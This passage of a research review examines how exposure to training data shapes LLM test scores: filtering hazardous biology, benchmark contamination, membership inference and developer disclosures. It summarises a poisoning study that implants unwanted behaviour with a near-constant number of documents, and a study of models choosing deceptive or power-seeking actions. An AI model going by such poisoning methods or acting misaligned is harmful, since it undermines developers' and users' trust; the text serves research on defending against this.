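The cloze format never shows the model the four options together. Guessing still scores 25%, so the filtered models were close to chance. On the full multiple-choice test, the strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. By the same measure, Anthropic's filter removed a third, from a model that had much less knowledge to begin with.

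Filtering caused no clear loss on the general tests. The score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter, but was 44.8% with the weak one. The model trained with the weak filter did 7 points better than the unfiltered model at predicting the last word of a passage. Removing biology probably didn't cause that gain, so a difference of a point or two between single runs isn't strong evidence of an effect.

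The experiment shows that something in the removed text gave the unfiltered model its extra knowledge, but not which documents did so or how many. The list removed about one document in twelve, and most of these were probably harmless, since relevant documents are much rarer on the web than in the test set. A version that used the classifier in both phases removed less text and still lowered the cloze score to 25.7%.

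### Answer shortcuts in WMDP

Part of the multiple-choice score doesn't reflect knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They also gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored 50%, 51% and 55%. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3, reportedly has no training data from after December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so its score is unlikely to come from memorised test questions.

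All three models guessed the right option on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the test. Three models choosing at random would all be right on fewer than 2%. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions to make a more robust version with 868 questions. On the 405 they removed, the unfiltered model scored 73%, and the model with the strong filter, which had trained on little of the relevant biology, still scored 49%.

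The robust version still contains some questions that a model can guess. Given only the answer options, Llama 3.3 chose correctly on 696 of the original 1,273 questions. Excluding the 405 that all three models got right this way, it chose correctly on 291 of the remaining 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 27% and 29% for the other two models. The filtered models' scores of 34% and 35% on the robust version could therefore come mostly from such guesses, although Llama 3.3 is ten times their size and probably better at guessing.

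The cloze version hides the alternatives. The software puts each answer after the question separately and calculates the probability the model assigns to it. It averages over the answer's tokens, because otherwise long answers would nearly always score lower than short ones. The answer with the highest average counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

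A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions along with the biology. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents screened with the keyword list. Both gained about 2 points on the robust version, but the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain it.

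A test's format can affect scores as much as the training data does. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on WMDP's biology questions. It scored 79.2% on multiple choice, but 42.7% when it had to write its own answers and an AI judge graded them. Some of that drop may come from questions that are unclear without their options. The drop is still larger than the one either filter caused on any version of the test, so researchers should compare filtered and unfiltered models only within one format.

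### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model could use information it hadn't memorised. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each from the abstract of a different biology paper. Experts should know the answers, while non-experts should find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well in the open-book version, which included the abstract in the prompt.

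Filtering had therefore removed facts from the models' memory but left their ability to read a scientific abstract and pick out the answer. A low closed-book score doesn't show what a model could do with a search engine. The researchers add that the model may contribute little then, because a person with the same search engine could read the page directly. That argument holds when one abstract contains the answer, but less clearly when a task requires combining information from many papers.

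O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the papers on the hazardous subject to make them false and added them to the last phase of training. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which made guessing easier. If so, exposure to a subject can raise a model's score without teaching it any of the facts in the test.

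Further training on the missing subject can restore what filtering removed, though it generally takes more than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest, so Rathi and Radford tested whether it is better to filter individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related biology. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens in a corpus of educational web pages, then applied either loss masking or removal. Loss masking leaves the marked tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so they never appear in the model's input.

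Experiments on models with 521 million parameters varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, both methods brought scores on two medical exams close to chance without harming performance in unrelated subjects. Token filtering reduced performance on medical questions more than document filtering did, and it did no more harm to biology, where scores fell only slightly.

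To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge ratio of compute. For example, if ten times the compute cut the loss by a tenth, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50% higher. The 7,000 figure also seems to be an extrapolation. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used less than 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so no unfiltered model in the study was weak enough to match the largest model trained with token removal.

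Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models, from 61 million parameters up to 1.8 billion, though the direction of this trend is more certain than its magnitude. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models that learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, increasing model size improved the filtered models 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins.

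An average drop in performance can make a filter's effect look more general than it is. In the largest protein model, a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the drop on the main prediction task. The unfiltered models also predicted that family best, so filtering had more ability to remove there than in other families.

Filtering also depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors had the largest effect. Setting a lower threshold, so that the classifier missed less medical text, made up for a weak classifier but also removed more harmless text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares filtering with a method that trains a separate, removable part of the network on each sensitive subject. The two methods performed about equally well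 with complete labels in models with up to 5 billion parameters, but filtering was far worse at removing the unwanted ability when the labels were partial.

The trend with size may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that filtering misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the same possibility as an open question and cites a case where one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models.

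### Adding copies of a test

Researchers can also add text in controlled amounts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test into web data and trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on the result. MATH has 5,000 competition problems, and models must write out a solution instead of choosing an option.

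Adding up to about 10 copies of the test made little difference to the number of problems solved. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and approached the maximum with the most copies. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of all its training tokens, a far larger share than any test is likely to have in a real corpus.

The models had learned only the exact text. The researchers tested them on reworded problems with the same numbers and, separately, on the original wording with new numbers. The largest model solved at most 0.04% of either set, at any dose. Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on varied duplicates improved scores on new problems. They fine-tuned much larger models that already had some ability, so model size may explain the difference as much as variety does.

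Far fewer copies were enough to improve how well the models predicted the solutions. With a single copy in the corpus, most models had a lower loss on the test than the researchers estimated they could reach with unlimited training on clean data. Training on the test can therefore raise the probability a model assigns to the right answer long before the model can write that answer out. Tests that compare the probabilities of given answers, such as the cloze version of WMDP, may be affected by numbers of copies too small to change the results of a written test.

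Memorised solutions were also fragile. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. One wrong token is enough to stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and a long solution has many tokens where this can happen.

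### Changing behaviour instead of knowledge

Training data can also affect what a model tends to do. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether training a model on text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power makes it more likely to choose such actions. Each of its 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions. One action is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the assistant's developers or users would want. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety.

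The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary data, another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out, and the other two on ordinary data plus synthetic documents. In these documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens, AI systems faced similar situations and behaved either well or badly. About 2,800 synthetic documents covered each article question, but none covered the textbook questions.

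| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and the effect persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples added made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Adding the examples lowered the average score on seven general tests by 2 to 4 points.

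Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show that it preferred misaligned actions. Contamination partly explains the fall to 9% on the article questions, because thousands of documents described almost the same situation and the desired choice. The textbook questions are better evidence, since no synthetic documents covered them. But the same model wrote both sets in the same format, and in both the right choice is the one an AI safety writer would approve of. The trained model may have learned to recognise that choice in a written question, which is easier than behaving well during a long task.

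The timing of the exposure also mattered. With good examples added throughout training, the model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. With about a tenth as much of this text, added only in the last 1% of training, the rate was 15.2%. Counting the text without recording when the model trained on it would not capture the effect of timing.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for knowledge than for behaviour. A precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning it. Rudeness and willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. In two studies they discuss, models whose training data had toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data.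 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Removing knowledge can also affect which questions a model refuses. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but models with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Lee, Han and Yun's results were less favourable to removal. Across 24 runs, models that retained more of their hazardous knowledge refused more selectively. Both results can be right. A model may easily detect that a subject is unfamiliar, but it can't tell dangerous questions from harmless ones within a subject it hasn't learned. Consistent with this, Rathi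 and Radford's filtered models had trouble distinguishing two medical specialties.

### Absolute count or share of the corpus

Controlled training experiments give mixed evidence on whether the number of documents teaching a skill or their share of the corpus determines what a model learns. If 1,000 documents teach a skill and a developer doubles the corpus by adding unrelated text, the number stays at 1,000 but the share halves.

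Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether someone could implant an unwanted behaviour in a model by slipping documents into its pretraining corpus. About the same number of documents was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, although the documents' share of the largest corpus was only about a fortieth of their share of the smallest. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, limits the finding to simple, low-stakes behaviours in one experimental setup.

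In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages mixed with short biographies of invented people, then tested whether the models could recall details such as a person's birth city. They found that recall depended on the biographies' share of the training data. When biographies made up 20% of the tokens, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy rose steadily once the share passed 30%.

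The researchers explain this threshold as competition for space. A model can store only a limited amount of information, its capacity M, which in earlier experiments was about two bits per parameter. Training favours whatever reduces the total loss most. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as A ÷ M^α, where A and α are constants, then one more unit of capacity spent on web text reduces the loss by:

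αA ÷ M^(α+1)

Spending that unit on a fact reduces the loss roughly in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the corpus. The model should therefore learn the fact only if f is above a threshold:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it has capacity left for rarer facts. In the experiments, the exponent α + 1 was about 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

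This explanation implies that removing some biographies from the training data can increase the total number of details a model recalls, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. A model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy. When they discarded half of the biographies and trained on the rest twice as often, the model recalled 37% of the details in the full set. They also found a threshold for calculating the slope between two points, so the pattern isn't limited to facts.

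The two findings are easier to reconcile when the corpus grows along with the model, as it did in Souly and colleagues' main experiments. The number of documents needed is the threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus. This made-up example uses an exponent of 1.15:

| | Small model | Same model, ten times the corpus | Ten times the model and the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
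| Threshold frequency | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 140,000 |
| Documents needed | 1,000 | 10,000 | About 700 |

When the model and the corpus both grow tenfold, the number of documents needed barely changes. When only the corpus grows, the theory predicts that the number grows with it, and Schaeffer and colleagues' results fit this prediction. When they trained a heavily contaminated model on more fresh web text without adding copies of MATH, it became worse at predicting the test solutions.

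The theory doesn't fully explain the implanted behaviours, because Anthropic describes the number of documents required as near-constant regardless of the size of the training data. A simple behaviour triggered by an unusual phrase probably takes very little capacity, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it, whereas a million biographies take a lot of capacity. WMDP's subjects seem closer to the biographies because they involve many separate facts, but no experiment has measured the threshold for them.

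A researcher should therefore report the count, the size of the corpus and the size of the model together. A filter that removes 99% of 100,000 relevant documents leaves 1,000, which might be too few for a small model to learn from but enough for a large one. This could also produce the reversal that Rathi and Radford warn about, in which filtering seems to work better as models grow, until the remaining text is enough for the largest ones to learn from.

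## Estimating exposure when the training data are secret

Most ways of estimating exposure need a searchable training corpus, but the developers of the most capable models don't release theirs. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Nobody outside Anthropic can count the training documents behind that ability. Outsiders can only search a public corpus as a substitute, look for traces of the training data in the model, or rely on what the developer discloses.

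### Searching a proxy corpus

A proxy corpus is a public corpus that a researcher searches in place of a secret one. The best evidence for this approach comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who counted the relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five public corpora and calculated the rank correlation between the counts in each pair of corpora.

The correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Wikipedia's were the lowest, at 0.87 to 0.91, and the other four corpora all correlated with one another at 0.94 or higher. Ranking the questions by OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the Pile (0.96), although the Pile is 21 times as large. A fact that is common in one public corpus is therefore usually common in the others.

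The agreement between corpora may be weaker for other questions. The corpora share some sources, since the Pile includes Wikipedia, and both the Pile and C4 include pages from Common Crawl. Kandpal and colleagues used the same entity linker throughout, so its mistakes probably affected the same questions in every corpus. The counts for TriviaQA also vary widely, with most questions having between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Questions from one narrow specialty would have more similar counts, so small differences between corpora could reorder them.

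A rank correlation also doesn't show that the counts themselves are similar. If one corpus had a hundred times as many documents about every fact, the correlation would still be 1. To estimate counts for GPT-3, whose training data are secret, Kandpal and colleagues scaled up the counts from OpenWebText:

estimated count = count in proxy × (size of secret corpus ÷ size of proxy)

If a proxy corpus of 10 billion tokens contained 20 relevant documents, the estimate for a secret corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be 20,000. This assumes that relevant documents are the same share of both corpora. Uneven repetition alone could make the estimate wrong by a factor of eight, since Olmo 3 trained on mathematical pages about eight times as often as on ordinary web pages. Kandpal and colleagues put their GPT-3 results in an appendix because they were also unsure of the models' exact sizes and whether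 OpenAI had fine-tuned them.

For newer models, even the size of the corpus may be unknown. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest of the form's three brackets. The only text dataset it names is Common Crawl.

According to the rest of the summary, OpenAI also trained on private datasets, conversations from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and examples of work it hired professionals to create. The data include more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts. A public text corpus contains little or none of this, so using one as a proxy could produce counts that are too low.

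Synthetic text could also change the ranking. OpenAI used AI models to produce more training data for subjects, languages and tasks where data are scarce. A subject that is rare in public text could therefore be common in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

A proxy count can be far too high for hazardous subjects if the developer filtered them from the training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a model card in which OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight models, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Such a filter probably removes specialised papers more often than passing mentions, so it could also change which facts are most common within the subject. For a WMDP biology question, a proxy count measures how widely public text covers the fact, but the model may have trained on much less of that text.

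*Adam's Law* (2026) uses online sources to estimate how common a text is, then adjusts that estimate using text from the model itself. It has the model write continuations of texts from a dataset and measures frequency again in those continuations. The second estimate gets extra weight when the first is negligible. This could badly underestimate exposure to hazardous subjects, because a model trained to refuse would write little about a subject it knows well.

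### Estimating frequency from internal representations

Other methods look for traces of the training data inside the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, predict how often a term appeared in training from how simply the model represents facts about it. They use facts that share a relation, such as which instrument a musician plays:

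1. The model processes "Miles Davis plays the". The researchers record its hidden state, a list of numbers representing what it has processed, at two points: s, at the musician's name in a middle layer, and o, at the end of the text in the last layer. The model predicts "trumpet" from o.
2. They use eight musicians to fit one linear function for the whole relation, o ≈ βWs + b. W is a matrix that describes how o changes when s changes slightly, β is a scaling factor, and b is a constant vector.
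3. They test the function on other musicians. Faithfulness is how often it gives the same answer as the model. Causality is how often the researchers can use it to edit s so that the model gives a different answer they have chosen, such as "guitar".

In two OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names in a fact appeared together. In the 7-billion-parameter model, causality was nearly perfect for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter model. It didn't matter whether the pairs reached the threshold early or late in training.

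Merullo and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the frequency of an answer, such as "trumpet", from these measures and the language model's confidence and accuracy. For relations excluded from the statistical model's training data, about 70% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. The mean absolute error was 2.1 on a natural logarithmic scale, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about eight (e²·¹ ≈ 8). A version that used only confidence and accuracy had an error of 4.2, or a factor of about 67.

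A researcher studying a model with secret training data would have to fit the predictor on a model with public data, then apply it to the secret-data model. Merullo and colleagues tested this approach with OLMo and GPT-J, which both have public training data. The table shows the share of predictions that fell within a factor of ten of the true value.

| What it predicts | Fitted on | Tested on | All measures | Confidence and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
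|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of the answer | OLMo | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Count of the answer | GPT-J | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Count of both names together | OLMo | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Count of both names together | GPT-J | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The number of times both names appear together is the better measure of exposure to a fact, but Merullo and colleagues consider predictions of this number barely better than guessing the average. The accuracy percentages are high mainly because most true counts are close to the average.

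Individual predictions can be very poor. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The method predicted 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

The method also seems unsuited to rare facts. Given five examples, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Its causality for that relation was 44%. A model can therefore recall rare facts without having the simple representation that this method measures.

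An outsider also can't apply the method to most leading models, because it requires their internal states. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model that provides them. It also found that no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a 2021 model, has provided the probability of any token a user chooses, which many other methods need.

### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

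Membership inference is guessing from a model's outputs whether it trained on a particular text. The simplest version checks how well the model predicts the text. But a model can also predict a text well because the text is formulaic, like a standard legal notice.

Stronger versions correct for this with reference models, which resemble the target model and each train on a random half of a dataset, so about half of them have trained on any given text in it. If those models typically have a loss of 2.9 on the text and the others 3.1, a target model with a loss of 2.91 probably trained on it too. The method makes mistakes because losses vary within each group and overlap between the two.

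In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well this can work. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training text above a random text the model didn't train on. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results with 128 reference models for each target. The target models trained on each text once, with 20 tokens of training data per parameter.

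| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1.018 billion | 0.553 |

Adding reference models would hardly help, since doubling their number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. But training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Membership inference is therefore better at detecting a text that a developer repeated than one that appeared once.

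Membership inference is probably even weaker for today's large models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models trained on more data with fewer passes retain less signal from each text. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 850. An outsider also can't afford to train 128 copies of a leading model, and doesn't know how its developer trained it.

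Methods that save compute by not using reference models often do no better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared training texts with texts written after the model's cut-off date. Hayes and colleagues point out that this makes the results unreliable, because the texts differ in age as well as in whether the model was trained on them.

Testing many texts together is more promising. If a method ranks a training text above an unseen one only 55% of the time, averaging its scores over 500 of each would usually be enough to tell the two groups apart. The groups have to be alike in every other way. WMDP's withheld biology questions are not an ideal comparison group for the public ones, because they were withheld for being sensitive and so differ in subject.

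Researchers can also look for signs that a model trained on a full copy of a test. Zhang and colleagues describe two methods. One gives the model the test's name and the start of a question, then checks whether it completes the rest. The other checks whether the model assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in other orders. Both can miss a test that appeared only a few times in the training data, and a developer could train the model not to show signs of memorization.

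Most of these methods give a yes-or-no answer about a particular text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) comes closer to measuring exposure. It tracks how a model's uncertainty and its loss on a text change as exposures rise from 0 to 16 in controlled further training. But even a perfect count of one text's appearances would leave out every other document that states the same fact.

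*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and looks for data that would have worked as well as the original fine-tuning data. This could suggest what kind of data a developer used, but the model didn't necessarily train on the texts the method selects.

### What developers disclose about test overlap

Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine met their standard, which required either public training data or figures for the overlap between training and test data, with a clear description of the method. Four had public training data, and the other five, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Apple's models and Writer's Palmyra, qualified through their overlap figures. Of the 21 that fell short, 20, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, had no published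 overlap analysis. The other was Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which Google had published an analysis but too little about its method.

The later audit by Islam and Zaman had a stricter overlap standard. Figures for a few selected benchmarks weren't enough to meet it, and no release did. Newer reports can also leave out details that earlier ones gave. Meta named the data sources for Llama 1 and gave the share of training data from each, but its reports on later Llama models had no equivalent breakdown.

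Some recent disclosures are much more detailed. In April 2026, Anthropic devoted a section of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview to contamination. It describes several checks:

- For CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, Anthropic searched the full pretraining mix for questions with distinctive answers and found most of the question-answer pairs. It then altered 100 items so that the answers changed. The model scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably contributed little.
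- For SWE-bench, a set of software problems, an AI judge compared the model's solutions with the official ones. Removing the 8% to 15% of problems that looked memorised reduced the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points.
- For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the model scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without tools or prior reasoning. Some of its answers without tools still included long deductions. Among short answers, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.
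- For MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images from exams and textbooks, Anthropic found many of the images in the training data. It couldn't easily write equivalent questions, so it left out the score.

The CharXiv check shows how a developer can disclose that a test is in its training corpus, and estimate the effect on scores, without releasing the data. An outsider could repeat the comparison of original and altered items but could not search the corpus.

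Developers can also write new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The new version makes exposure less likely but may not rule it out. According to OpenAI's training summary, its web crawling ended in about May 2026, but the latest collection date for any training data was 6 August.

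Developers' disclosures about training data can contain mistakes. Anthropic first reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. It later corrected the card to say that it had also trained on the public test set. The published scores came from a separate set that it hadn't trained on. In its card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledges that decontamination "is not an exact science".

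### What developers disclose about filtering

Developers disclose less about hazardous text. OpenAI's statement about its open-weight models mentions biosecurity, but the data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only a filtering pipeline and the removal of personal information. The longer European summary mentions filtering for quality, safety and illegal content, but doesn't mention weapons or give any overlap figures.

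Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes safety filtering of, for example, pornographic, violent and child-abuse material. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier card for training data. Google (2026) also uses one European summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, so readers can't easily tell how the data changed between models.

The training-data section of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 mentions "deduplication and classification" but doesn't list the subjects the classifiers detect. Chen and colleagues reported an experiment, so their results aren't evidence that Anthropic filters the training data for its released models in the same way.

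Anthropic comments on exposure in its card for Claude Sonnet 5, attributing any cybersecurity skill to the model's general capabilities "rather than targeted training". The model could still have trained on a great deal of ordinary text about security.

### What a developer could publish

A developer could publish much better exposure estimates without releasing its corpus. This made-up example is for a test of 1,000 questions on veterinary medicine, a subject the developer has tried to filter out.

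| Measure | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Data searched | 10 trillion tokens from all stages of training, collected up to May 2026 |
| Questions with a verbatim copy | 12 |
| Questions with a semantic duplicate | 85, using a search that found 88% of deliberately planted paraphrases |
| Questions by number of relevant documents | None: 40; 1–9: 160; 10–99: 350; 100–999: 300; 1,000 or more: 150 |
| Relevant documents that state the fact | 33% of 300 read by hand (95% range 28–39%) |
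| Veterinary text left after filtering | None in 30,000 random documents, so probably below 0.01% |
| Score on original and reworded questions | 71% and 69% |

None of these figures reveals a website, a licensing deal or a passage of text. That matters because companies keep their data secret for competitive reasons and over copyright concerns, as Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune. For a hazardous subject, grouped counts are also safer, because a count for each question could show which dangerous facts are easiest to find.

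A large developer could afford to run the searches. At infini-gram's rates, indexing 10 trillion tokens would take about two weeks on one machine and 70 terabytes of disk space. Counting entities or judging semantic duplicates would cost much more, but a developer could do either on a random sample and report the uncertainty.

A government evaluator with access to the corpus could produce the same table, so readers wouldn't have to trust the developer's figures. The index would have to stay on the developer's computers, because anyone who has it can reconstruct the training text. If the evaluator also wants to keep its questions secret from the developer, it could run the search on an isolated machine that releases only the totals.

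The figures would be easier to compare if every developer used the same method. Zhang and colleagues tried to organise this with shared benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but few others joined. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives for transparency. A government could provide an incentive by making such searches a condition of its own testing.

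## Reading a dangerous capability result in the light of exposure

How exposure should change the reading of a test score depends on what the score is for. People use a high score on a test of hazardous biology to answer three different questions:

- Can the model do this now?
- Will it manage related tasks that it hasn't seen?
- How much uplift does it give, meaning how much more can a person do with the model than with the other means available?

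Memorised knowledge counts in full towards what a model can do now if an ordinary request brings it out. When a model that has memorised a dishwasher's manual gives the right steps for clearing an error code, the owner has no reason to care whether it remembered them or worked them out. But an ordinary request may not bring the knowledge out. Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost nearly all their memorised solutions when sampling became more random, and Nishida and colleagues' models often failed when a question used an unfamiliar name. A test worded like the training text can therefore overstate what a user would get.

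If a model has memorised a repair manual, that is much weaker evidence that it could repair a machine nobody has written about than that it could repair the one in the manual. This matters for dangerous projects because anyone attempting one will probably run into failures that no document describes. To find out whether a model could help with those failures, evaluators need new tasks or a control benchmark.

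Uplift depends on what the person could do without the model. Text that appears thousands of times in a training corpus is usually easy to find online, so a model that repeats it may add little for someone who would have searched anyway.

### When the information is already public

Someone who finds a page still has to understand and use it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a PhD in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The results were full of codes and confidence scores that meant little to the journalist. Claude could explain the terms, but the journalist thought assembling enough information to act on would still be exhausting.

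Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured how much models help novices beyond internet search in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They gave biology novices eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with internet access but no models had taken four of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three.

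In the Long-Form Virology task, the researchers gave the novices the key published paper. They describe the results as more a test of interpreting a paper, with or without a model, than of searching the literature. Supplying the paper probably left less room for uplift, because the novices didn't need a model's help to find it.

The study also shows that exposure can affect the people in a trial. A few participants found questions from two of the tests posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues ended data collection early for one and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. If an internet-only group can look up a test's answers, its score rises and the measured uplift shrinks, even though a real project would have no answer key.

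Uplift also varies with the person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares each person's existing expertise, money and equipment to the rungs of a ladder. A model adds some of the missing rungs, and the danger depends on how many are still missing. On that view, common facts probably give more uplift to novices, since experts already know them. Rare facts could help experts more, because experts can recognise which ones matter.

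### Four combinations of exposure and score

A model's score and its exposure to the tested material can each be high or low, and every combination has several possible explanations. Some involve elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show what it can do.

| Exposure | Score | Possible explanations | Tests that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model recalls the test items, recalls the facts behind them, or has a general skill | Reword the questions, change details so that the answers change, and set new tasks in the same field |
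| High | Low | The model refuses, the elicitation is poor, or the model never learned the material | Count refusals separately, allow reasoning, add example answers, and fine-tune on the test's format |
| Low | High | The search missed some exposure, the answers are available in some other way, or the model generalises | Write questions after data collection ends, show the options without the questions, and read the logs |
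| Low | Low | The model lacks the facts, can't apply them, refuses, or needs better elicitation | Put a relevant document in the prompt, then give a hint, and count refusals separately |

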